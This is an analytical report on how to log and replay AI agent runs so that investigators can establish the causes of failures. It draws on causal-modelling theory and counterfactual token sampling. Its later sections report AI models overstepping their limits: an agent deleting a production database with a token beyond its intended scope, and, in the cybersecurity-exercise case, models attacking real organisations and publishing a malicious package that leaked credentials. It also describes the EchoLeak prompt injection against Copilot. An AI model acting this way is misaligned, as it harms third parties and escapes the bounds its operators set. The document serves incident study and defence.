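Halpern and Hitchcock argue that in cases of preemption, anyone who claims that one event rather than another was the cause needs a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. In a shooting with two suspects, that might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. The variable doesn't have to concern timing, so an investigator may find the evidence outside the gate. For example, if commands released by a rule ran under a service account and commands released by a person ran under that person's account, the database server's login records would show which permission took effect.

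Some added variables, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, leave the verdicts unchanged. In the story of Suzy and Billy, the added variables create a new path, because the hit by Suzy's rock prevents a hit by Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that new variables change the verdicts only if they change the pattern of paths. If they are right, a detailed account of how the gate sent the command to the server is less useful than a single entry showing that the gate canceled its request to Dana.

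A log can also be too thin because it records too few distinct values for an event. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock take from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers obey the higher rank if orders conflict. A model whose only values are "ordered them to march" and "gave no order" cannot represent that precedence, because it has no conflicting orders. A log that records only whether a rule allowed a command has the same defect. It would record "not allowed" both for a command that no rule matches and for one that a deny rule matches. In Claude Code, where deny rules come first, an approver may be able to release the first command but cannot release the second.

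It is also a mistake to use one variable for two separate events. Suppose a variable equals 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. It cannot represent both rocks hitting, or neither, and in a model that uses it the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw. A log field that must name either a rule or an approver has a similar limitation. It is safer to record separately, for each permission, whether the gate checked it, what the result was and whether the gate acted on it.

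Events at different times also need separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and whose campfire will burn the forest. If a single "fire" variable covers both months, the camping and the fire each depend on the other, and the equations have no consistent solution. The same problem arises when an agent checks a database, changes it and checks it again, so the log needs to record the state of the database at each check, not only at the end.

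### Checks that never ran

Most logs list what happened, but an omission can also be a cause. Suppose the company has a guard program that blocks a deletion if it finds live connections. Let G be 1 if the guard runs and 0 if it doesn't. Since "orders" was in use, the equation becomes D = M AND (P OR A) AND NOT G. The guard did not run in this incident (G = 0). If it had, the data would have survived, so the omission is a but-for cause.

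But the same reasoning applies to every other precaution that would have worked. A colleague could have looked at Dana's screen, or the cloud provider could have called the company to confirm. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, but few people would say they all caused his illness to continue.

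Their solution is the normality ranking described earlier, in which a higher number means a less normal situation. What happened, with one doctor assigned and nobody treating the patient, has rank 2. If the assigned doctor had treated him, the rank would have been 1, which is more normal, so this doctor's omission is a cause. If a different doctor had treated him, the rank would have been 3, which is less normal, so the other doctors' omissions are not causes. By the same reasoning, the guard's absence is a cause if the guard normally runs before deletions, and the missing telephone call is not a cause.

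People may disagree about what counts as normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list statistical regularities, moral judgments, institutional policies and standards of proper functioning as possible standards. They cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a department that let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to do so. Participants were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's, even though the situations were otherwise similar. If written policy required the guard but someone had switched it off six months earlier, running it would be normal by policy but abnormal by frequency. The investigator would need both the policy and the guard's run history, and would have to say which norm the verdict relied on.

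### Does this make the cause a matter of choice?

Halpern and Hitchcock partly concede the objection that modelers can get any verdict they like. They accept that a modeler can make any claim of actual causation false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, also accept that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for.

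Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved a result that seems to make the problem worse. For any two unrelated events, the answer to whether one caused the other can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added to the model. For example, an agent might print a greeting and later delete a database. We can add a background condition X that always equals 1 in practice, and stipulate that the deletion would fail if the greeting were missing and X were 0. The relations among the old variables stay the same, but the 2005 version of the definition lets us suppose that X is 0, so the greeting becomes a cause of the deletion. Adding another variable can cancel this verdict, and adding a further one can restore it.

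So if investigators could add any imaginable variable, they could never use a log to rule out an irrelevant event as a cause. Halpern answers that X = 0 is a highly abnormal value. He proved that if the definition takes normality into account, and it is abnormal for each new variable to depart from its equation, added detail cannot turn a non-cause into a cause, though it can still turn a cause into a non-cause. Under those conditions, a finding that Dana's acceptance did not cause the loss is more secure against later discoveries about the mechanism than a finding that it did.

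Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a modeler has to defend these choices. For example, a lawyer who blames faulty brakes must justify the model behind the claim, and the other side can attack it. If adding more variables beyond some point no longer changes the verdict on the cause, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached at that point.

This reply works better for variables than for norms, because an engineer can test a disputed mechanism in the gate, but no experiment will show whether policy or habit should define what is normal. For the test of logs to be useful, investigators should consider only mechanisms with some evidence in the design, the code or past behavior. They should also state their norms before they calculate a verdict.

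### Methods that start from a log

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) defines the causes of security failures among interacting programs directly in terms of logs. The log lists the steps each program took, identified by line number, and matches every message sent with the step that received it. The analysis also needs the programs and their starting data.

The first of two phases finds a shortest initial portion of the log that guarantees the violation, meaning that every possible run containing those steps and exchanges ends in the same violation. The second phase removes steps whose results made no difference. It replaces a step with one that only returns an arbitrary value, and checks whether the violation still follows for every such value. The smallest set of steps that passes is an actual cause.

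The main example from Datta and colleagues is a user who asks three notaries whether a server's encryption key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the attacker obtains the user's password. The user's program needs all three replies to continue, but any two false ones are enough to make it accept the key. Datta and colleagues therefore find three independent causes, each with a different pair of notaries. An analyst could not tell from an ordinary list of messages that the content of the third reply was irrelevant, and would also need the program that counted the votes.

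This method's log can omit message content because the analyst can recompute it from the programs and starting data. The analyst can't recompute a language model's messages without the model and its random noise, so an agent's log has to include the content unless both were kept. The method also excludes violations that depend on the order of unconnected steps, such as two agents overwriting the same file. For those, the log would need the overall order of events as well as the matched messages.

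Datta and colleagues distinguish the program each party should have run from the one it actually ran. They illustrate the difference with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before his plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the cause was a part the maintenance staff had failed to replace.

A second line of work examines which broken rules contributed to a failure. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* explains that establishing liability requires evidence of a fault and of a causal link between the fault and the damage, and that this link is especially hard to assess when there are several faults. In *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, Gössler and Le Métayer take a single recorded run and ask what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei,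 2014) extends the approach to systems in which timing matters.

Their method requires a trace of each component, a specification of its correct behavior and the safety property that the whole system violated, but not the component's internal workings. The analyst keeps each suspect component's trace up to the point where the component broke its specification, and removes whatever the other components could not have done without that failure. The analyst then considers every way the run could have continued correctly. If the safety property holds in all of them, the failure was a cause.

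In one example, three processes take turns using a resource, and two of them start too early. Only one of the two overlaps with the process before it, so only that early start caused the conflict. Simply pasting a correct trace into the record would not establish this, because the resource's own trace would still show the early access and the combined record would describe an impossible run. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) reports a counterexample in which an approach by Gössler and colleagues missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component affected another.

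In the case of the deleted database, this method would identify the registry as a cause, because its specification surely required correct labels. It might not identify rule 7, because it analyzes only components that broke their specifications. If the rule's specification was "agents may delete databases", the gate followed it exactly. The Halpern-Pearl definition can count the rule as a cause even though the gate didn't malfunction. A company that wants to use the trace-based method must keep the specifications that were in force at the time, including what it expected of the model. The analysis cannot start if those specifications are vague.

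### What to record about tools and permission rules

By this test, a log needs a field if, without that field, two plausible models fit the log but imply different causes of the failure.

| Field | Causal question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Request as issued | Did the model ask for this action, or did the harness alter the request? |
| Target as resolved | Did the name in the request lead to the database that the registry described? |
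| Command as executed | Did the tool do more than the model requested, such as deleting snapshots too? |
| Full reply | Did the tool return false information, or did the model misread true information? |
| Errors | Did the model act on a real answer, or on a default value after a failed lookup? |
| Order of events | Which permission took effect first, and had anyone corrected the label before the model read it? |
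| Rule version and text | Would the rule, as it stood at the time, have allowed the command? |
| Branch of the rule that fired | Which condition in the rule let the command through? |
| Checks skipped | Would a check that normally runs have stopped the command? |
| Authority used | Would the command have failed with a narrower credential? |

The line "orders: label = test" in the example log is ambiguous without the full reply and any errors. The registry may have held a wrong label, or the lookup may have timed out and the tool filled in "test" as a default. Correcting the registry entry would have prevented the deletion only if the lookup had worked. The reply might also have included a warning about live connections that the log's author left out to save space.

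A name such as "orders" can refer to different databases in testing and production. If the registry's label was correct for the test copy, but a connection setting sent the command to the production server, the setting was a cause and the registry was not at fault. The log line for the command would be the same whether the setting or the registry was wrong. An investigator needs the server address and the database's permanent identifier, recorded when the tool resolved the name.

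Timestamps alone may not establish the order of events. The example log had three identical times, and clocks on different machines can disagree. Separate entries for the request, each decision, the release and the completion would help, as would an identifier that links each reply to its request. Datta and colleagues' matched messages serve that purpose.

Recording only a rule's number is also insufficient, because someone may edit the rule after the incident and because a rule can contain alternative conditions. Suppose rule 7 allowed deletion if a database had the label "test" or had been idle for 30 days. If the gate allowed the command because of the label, a correct label might have kept the model from issuing the command and the gate from allowing it. But if "orders" had also been idle for 30 days, the gate would have allowed the command whatever the label. The log should therefore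 show the result of every condition the gate evaluated and which result it acted on.

If the log has no line for a check, the check may not have run, or it may have run without writing to the log. An explicit entry that the check was disabled, timed out or did not apply removes this doubt. The authority field would have been important in the PocketOS incident, where the agent made a deletion using a token intended for web domains. To determine whether the token's excessive permissions were a cause, an investigator needs to know which credential the deletion used, what it permitted and whether the agent had another one that would have worked. The corresponding fields about the people who approve actions depend on how one divides responsibility, which a later section covers.

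### Frameworks and standards for agent records

The list covers only tools and permission rules, while Ezell and colleagues cover the broader set of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors described earlier. Cognitive errors can occur when an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe behavior and don't imply a human-like mind.

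A table in their paper links each kind of record to the factors it can help identify. System documentation, change logs and the logs of scaffolding components can help identify system factors. User prompts, outside information and all the records about tools can help identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help identify all three groups of factors. System settings and access to the model can also help with all three, and are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

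The table is a good guide to where to look, but it covers each record separately. An investigator has to compare the tool's reply with the model's response to decide whether the registry returned misleading information or the model misread it. The tool's reply is therefore also evidence about a possible cognitive error, although the table links outside information and tool records only to contextual factors.

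Ezell and colleagues' case study of EchoLeak shows how a public record can be too thin to settle the cause. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories fit two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the malicious instructions from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate further, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text, along with documentation of Copilot's defenses and the later patch.

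For tools, they recommend that developers keep records of the actions attempted, the information returned, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. This covers much of the list above but omits skipped checks and which branch of a permission rule applied. They also warn that the agent's own log can be incomplete. For example, a web-browsing agent's log of screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

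*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering permission rules. It calls for incident monitoring to preserve changes in permissions and task specifications, documented safeguards, and approval and escalation pathways. However, it finds that there are no standardized requirements for monitoring and reporting, and that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the material users put into the context window.

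Technical standards supply only some of the missing information. OpenTelemetry's general format records when each operation started and ended, and which operation began it. A developer who also turns on the optional fields for tool calls gets the request, the reply and much of the order of events, but still can't tell the three gates apart. Developers can add their own fields, but investigators then have to learn what each company's fields mean. Claude Code's permission events provide more detail, but the broad value "config" still fits several models.

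PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, represents entities such as files, activities such as a deletion, and agents, which can be people, organizations or software. It can record that an activity used an entity or that one agent acted on behalf of another, so a developer could use it to record whose authority lay behind a command. But a PROV statement that the model's decision used the registry's reply is true whether M = L or M = 1, because it records that the reply was used, not whether the decision depended on it. The standard vocabulary also has no term for an activity that did not happen, so the guard that never ran would be missing from the record even if a developer added types for prompts and tool calls.

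## What must be kept to ask what would have happened otherwise?

In the deleted-database incident, an investigator has to run the model again with the right label to find out whether the wrong label led to the delete command (M = L) or was irrelevant (M = 1). But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. If it does not delete "orders" this time, the reason may be the corrected label or a different random draw. To tell which, the investigator has to reuse the random draws from the original run, and an ordinary log of inputs and outputs does not contain them.

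### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual about a past event has three steps. Abduction infers the context, meaning the hidden factors, from the evidence. Action changes one variable by an intervention. Prediction solves the causal model's equations again in the inferred context. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply the procedure to medicine, for example to ask whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. They infer the hidden factors from what happened to the patient, then use them to predict the outcome under the other treatment.

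For an agent, the context includes the model's sampling noise, N. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the model's behavior is M = f(L, N), where f is the model together with the program that samples its words. The log shows that L and M were both 1. Abduction finds the values of N for which f(1, N) = 1, action sets L to 0, and prediction computes f(0, N) for those values. If the result is always 0, the label was a but-for cause of the command. If some values give 0 and others give 1, the inputs and outputs alone are not enough to tell whether it was.

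### How a model picks its next word

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, a neural network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the sampler, then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. When it is near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token.

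The Gumbel-max construction is a way to write the draw so that the probabilities and the noise are separate. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the sampler draws a random number u(v) for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the v that maximizes log p(v) + u(v)

Each u(v) comes from the Gumbel distribution. A program can produce it by drawing r uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log r). With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly its intended probability. The prompt affects only p, and all the randomness is in u, so an investigator can change the prompt and reuse the same u.

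Suppose the model's decision is a single token, "delete" or "skip". With the wrong label the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and with the right label they are 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives the totals for two possible sets of noise.

| Noise for "delete" and "skip" | Totals with the wrong label | Totals with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.78 and −1.11, so delete | −0.20 and 0.14, so skip |
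| 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.78 and −1.11, so delete | 0.80 and 0.14, so delete |

Either set of noise would have produced the same six-line log. Correcting the label would have kept the model from deleting the database with the first set, but not with the second.

### Generating the text that would have been

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) presents a sampler of this kind for two open models. In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra's search for a legendary island. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it matched the old one for several clauses before diverging, and it ended with a reunited couple instead of a lonely captain. Because the noise was the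 same, the researchers could attribute this difference to the name, which shows that even an apparently irrelevant change can alter what a model writes later.

They then replaced single tokens in the models' answers to 2,000 questions, two replacements per answer. For both models, the continuations stayed closer to the original text when the sampler reused the noise than when it drew new noise.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes 16 integers in the software they used, and regenerate the noise when they need it. Storing the noise itself would take far more space, because a reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 involves 100 million random numbers.

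If nobody stored the state, an investigator can still infer something about the noise from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this by randomly drawing noise that would have made the model choose the token that actually appeared. Many sets of noise meet that condition, so the method yields a range of possible counterfactuals. It also requires the model's probabilities for each token, so the investigator needs the model itself.

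One experiment used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. The edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. The experiment took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris and generated what the edited model would have written with compatible noise. About 55% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Many also changed unrelated details, such as the museum's founding date. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) later applied the method to student writing, reusing recovered noise to produce alternative versions.

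### Several kinds of noise fit the same text

Instead of using Gumbel noise, a sampler can draw a token by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then picks the token whose segment contains a random number between 0 and 1. The order of the segments does not affect how often each token appears, but it can change which token the same random number would have picked had the probabilities been different.

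Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Each outcome gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and a random number picks the segment. Outcome 2 occurs, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. An intervention would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which moves outcome 2 to the segment from 0 to 0.25. With the same random number, outcome 3 would have occurred if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders give the same probabilities before and after the intervention, so no amount of data on frequencies can show which is right.

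The first answer is also odd, because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules this answer out. Roughly, the outcome may switch to another only if the intervention multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the original's. Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition, but so do some other mechanisms. Chatzi and colleagues cite later arguments that stability does not suit every application and can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Ravfogel and colleagues show that Gumbel noise is the only possibility if each token's total is a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution. They borrow this assumption about the totals from a 1927 theory of human choice.

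Someone investigating an AI failure has an advantage over a doctor, because engineers wrote the sampler. If its code and random state were kept, the investigator knows how the draw works and doesn't have to assume it. A smaller assumption is still needed about which random numbers belong to which token when the new text has a different length. Suppose the model, given the right label, writes two more words before its command. A sampler that takes its random numbers in order would then choose the command using numbers that it had used for other words in the original run. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing a seed, the number that starts the random sequence, is therefore not enough.

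In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) tie each token's noise to its turn in the run, its line within the turn and its position in the line, so that later turns still receive their original noise if one turn becomes longer. In their tests on search agents, the correlation between the original and altered runs' outcomes was 0.57 with this method and 0.29 with one seed per run. Neither method is the only correct way to define "the same luck". Rerunning with the old seed shows what that software would have done, but an extra comma may change the result. An investigator should therefore say which method the result depends on.

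### Asking about this run or about the model

Replay reuses the recorded noise, so it shows what would have happened in this run. Resampling draws fresh noise many times, so it shows how often the model does something in that situation. If the model deletes "orders" in 30% of resamples with the right label, the company knows that its agent is dangerous even when the registry is correct, but not whether the right label would have saved the database that day.

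Surio and colleagues call the first question counterfactual and the second interventional. They note that comparing the original run with one fresh run mixes the effect of a decision with the effects of chance in later steps. To measure the problem, they took 1,036 decisions by a search agent and estimated the true average effect of each from 128 runs. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, a method that compared runs with independent noise got the direction of the effect wrong for 21.7%, while their method, which reused the noise, got it wrong for 6.9%. Reusing noise therefore helps even someone who only wants to know the model's tendency.

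Resampling also makes it harder to locate the decisive step, because redrawing one step means redrawing every later one. An early, irrelevant step can appear influential only because the rerun gave a later decision another chance. Shah handles this by looking for the last step at which a redraw still measurably changes the rate of bad outcomes. That step is usually the model's last real chance to avoid the failure, so finding it is useful for a repair, but the result still describes how the model tends to behave.

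Resampling will be the only option for many incidents, since few companies keep random states. Investigators have already used it on real failures, as the next section describes. It can also support a limited conclusion about the single run.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an event, given that both did occur. They call it the probability of necessity, or PN. If X is the event and Y the outcome:

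PN = P(Y would have been false had X been false | X and Y were both true)

Suppose an investigator resamples the deleted-database run many times, and harm follows in 80% of the resamples with the wrong label and 30% with the right one. If there were 100 equally likely sets of noise, 80 would lead to harm with the wrong label and 30 with the right one. The actual run used one of the 80, and the wrong label was necessary for the harm if that same set would not have led to harm with the right label.

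The resamples do not show how far the two groups overlap. If all 30 are among the 80, the right label would have prevented the harm in the other 50, and PN is 50/80, or 0.625. The overlap cannot be smaller than 10, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 sets. In that case the right label would have prevented the harm in 70, and PN is 70/80, or 0.875. Tian and Pearl's general formula, with a for the rate of harm with the event and b for the rate without it, is:

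max(0, a − b) / a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

The two samplers described above can reach the two ends of this range. If the whole decision is one draw between "delete" and "skip", Gumbel noise gives 0.625, and a sampler that puts the more likely token first on its line gives 0.875. The second sampler deletes with the wrong label when the random number is below 0.8, and with the right label when the number is at least 0.7, so only numbers from 0.7 to 0.8 lead to deletion with either label.

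The bounds require exogeneity, meaning that nothing else influenced both the label and the harm. Sampling noise meets this requirement because it has no connection to the registry. But if a single network fault had both corrupted the label and hidden a warning about live connections, the investigator would also have to reproduce the missing warning or correct for it.

PN is exactly 0.625 if we also assume what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that correcting the label never causes harm in a run that would otherwise have ended well. That is plausible, but resampling cannot prove it. For example, the corrected label "production" might occasionally lead the model to move the database somewhere safer and lose it in the process.

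Either way, PN is above one half. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often assigned responsibility when an event more than doubles the risk of harm, and show that such an increase guarantees a PN above 0.5 if exogeneity holds. The wrong label multiplied the risk by about 2.7. However, the rates are estimates. With 100 resamples per label, the 95% intervals run from about 71% to 87% and from 22% to 40%, and using the least favorable values, 71% and 40%, lowers the minimum PN to 0.44. With 1,000 resamples per label, the same calculation gives about 0.57.

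Additional records can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from measurements of other factors, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can also help. Suppose the provider split requests evenly between two versions of the model. The first does harm in 100% of resamples with the wrong label and 10% with the right one, and the second does harm in 60% and 50%. The averages are still 80% and 30%. If the log includes the version number and the first version handled the request, PN is exactly 0.9. If the second version handled it, PN lies anywhere between 0.17 and 0.83.

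The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an event was a but-for cause, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test. When the gate waits for a person before it applies rule 7, Dana's acceptance releases the command, but the acceptance has a PN of 0 because rule 7 would have released the command a minute later. Resampling therefore cannot replace the record of which permission took effect.

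### Why identical requests can get different answers

A hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where the sampler takes the most probable token and there is no sampling noise to record. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds up very many terms in this way. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and *AgentReplay* (2026) notes that one changed token can then lead to a different continuation.

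The order of the additions can change because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch and use different calculation routines for different batch sizes. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect an agent run. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that variation in batch size is the main reason for the differences, since "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

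The lab released routines that give a request the same result whatever the batch size, but they were slow at first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the slowdown as 61.5% in the lab's own report and 34.35% on average after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adapted the routines. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a run at a higher temperature can be reproducible too. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reported that one request for reproducible output could still force a whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

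Reproducible inference has since become faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that many fast routines already give consistent results, and that results vary because the choice among routines depends on the batch. By fixing the few values that determine this choice, it ran two large models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch in which a protected request runs, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the response time.

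A company has to turn such a mode on before the accident. If the original run used ordinary routines, a reproducible server will later give consistent answers, but they may not match the original. The investigator can limit the mismatch by feeding the model its recorded tokens up to the intervention, so that rounding differences can change only the text after it. The gaps between token scores also help show whether rounding could change a choice. In the first row of the table above, "skip" beats "delete" by 0.34 with the right label, which a small rounding difference would not reverse.

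Customers of a hosted model usually cannot choose which routines the server runs, and Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. His tool therefore reports how often a replayed step produces the same action as before. In his experience, a model run on one's own machine replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### What a replay needs

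| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights and exact version | A different model may respond differently to the same label. |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool descriptions | The model works under different instructions or with different options. |
| Full prompt at each step, after any compaction | The replay may include an early warning that the original prompt had lost. |
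| Sampler code, settings and random state | The model draws new noise, so the replay becomes a resample. |
| Numerical conditions, such as hardware, software version and batch | Rounding differences may change a token and everything after it. |
| Tool replies, including errors | Someone may have corrected the registry since the incident. |
| Clock | A rule about 30 idle days or a one-minute wait may give another result. |
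| Snapshot of the environment before the change | Nobody can find out what a different command would have done. |

Compaction shortens a long prompt. Codex partly encrypts the shortened version, so a customer with a complete transcript may still be unable to reconstruct what the model received.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for faithfully replaying a multi-agent run. The task, starting state, code and configuration must stay fixed. The agents' own software must behave the same way given the same inputs. The record must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Finally, the replay system must check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded reply. The model and outside services don't need to be reproducible, because the replay system never calls them. Replay is guaranteed to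 reproduce messages, decisions and the order of events, but not network delays or clock times. If a gate's decision depends on a timeout, its developer has to record the timeout as an event.

### What nobody can rewind

Recorded replies are enough only up to the intervention. Given the right label, the model might send a query to check whether "orders" has live connections. It never sent that query in the original run, so the record contains no reply. An investigator can get one by running the query on a restored snapshot, or can make up a plausible reply and accept that the counterfactual then depends on the invention.

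The snapshot has to be taken before the deletion and stored where the agent cannot reach it. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that its agent deleted, so they would have been useless for an investigation as well as for recovery.

Outside services are harder to restore. A company can copy its own database, but it can't copy a search engine or a bank's systems, or undo a customer's having read an email. Surio and colleagues limit their method to tools that can be replayed and say that live web searches and services that keep their own state need stored replies. When they randomly replaced 30% of the passages the search tool returned, the correlation between original and altered runs fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and demonstrates his method on mock tools.

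A simulator can stand in for the outside world if the investigator adjusts it to match the original conditions. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) tested this in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* with an agent that configures a mobile network. They knew the model's noise but had to infer the network's noise, such as the pattern of traffic, from the network's recorded performance. They then changed the user's request and ran the agent with a simplified simulator set to the inferred conditions. A detailed network emulator served as the real world, so they could check the results against what would have happened there.

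The simulator's average error in predicted data rates was 0.15 with the inferred conditions and 0.33 with random ones. A fresh run on the "real" network had an error of 0.28. A rough simulator with the right context was therefore more accurate than the actual system with the wrong one. However, the simulator shared the emulator's basic layout, and few companies have such a good model of the websites and people their agents deal with.

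Once a provider withdraws a model, even a customer with a perfect trace cannot test whether M = L held for that model. The successor's response to the right label is weak evidence about the retired model, because the successor has its own equation. Companies that run open models can keep the weights, and a model with 8 billion parameters takes up only about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For a closed model, the customer depends on the provider to keep the weights and run them on request.

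### Recording systems and their cost

Recording an agent's exchanges adds little delay. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that records each call an agent makes outside its own program, such as a call to a model, and can later play back the results. Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. In a test with a real model on a laptop, calls took about three seconds with or without recording, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The system replayed its test runs 20 times without divergence. Those runs used simulated model calls, so the result shows that playback works but doesn't show that a live model would give the same outputs again.

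Developers can often add recording without rewriting their agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a small program between three agent systems and their models. It captured every request and response, along with the tool use that followed. They published 220 failed runs, each with the software needed to run it again, and found that rerunning the agents modestly improved the search for the failing step.

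The amount of storage depends on how the developer saves the prompt. If a run has 1,000 steps and each step adds 200 tokens, at about four bytes per token, saving the whole prompt at every step takes about 400 megabytes because earlier text is saved again each time. Saving only the additions takes less than one megabyte and loses nothing, as long as the record also includes the result of every compaction.

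Agents that work by looking at a screen need more extensive records. The system in *Activity Frames* (2026) records screen activity continuously, using about 0.19 gigabytes per active day, but 18.5% of its frames lacked the structured description of buttons and fields that a replay uses to find its target. For those frames, a replay would have to use screen coordinates, which can miss the target if the layout has changed.

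For the deleted database, the snapshot would take up most of the storage and the trace very little. The company could reduce the storage needed by taking snapshots only before commands that destroy or overwrite data. The gate is a good place to take them because every such command has to pass through it, but the snapshot must finish before the gate releases the command.

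## What have investigators learned by re-running recorded failures?

In July 2026, Anthropic explained three failures of its own agents largely by what the models had written about their situation. The company withdrew that explanation in September. Its investigators had the same traces as in July, but they had since tested the models' stated reasons by re-running parts of the recorded runs with altered evidence.

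Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the systems of three real organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, which test whether a model can break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text, the flag. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it open. Claude Mythos 5 read that a fictional company's employees would install a package with a certain name, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target, attacked a real company instead, and later stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional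 target.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated. In July, Anthropic criticized how far the model had gone but accepted that it had believed this. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the setup was more at fault than the model's conduct. For Mythos 5, this explanation implies the but-for claim that the model would not have published the package if it had recognized that the internet was real.

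In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). The misconfiguration is a but-for cause under either explanation, since a properly isolated exercise would have kept the models away from real systems. The experiments concern what the models contributed.

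### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet by separately showing each tool output from the run to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases (about 1%), treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the other 27%.

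This supports the claim that the text accumulated during the run changed how the model interpreted the same evidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because the fresh copies, unlike the original model, had to answer a direct question.

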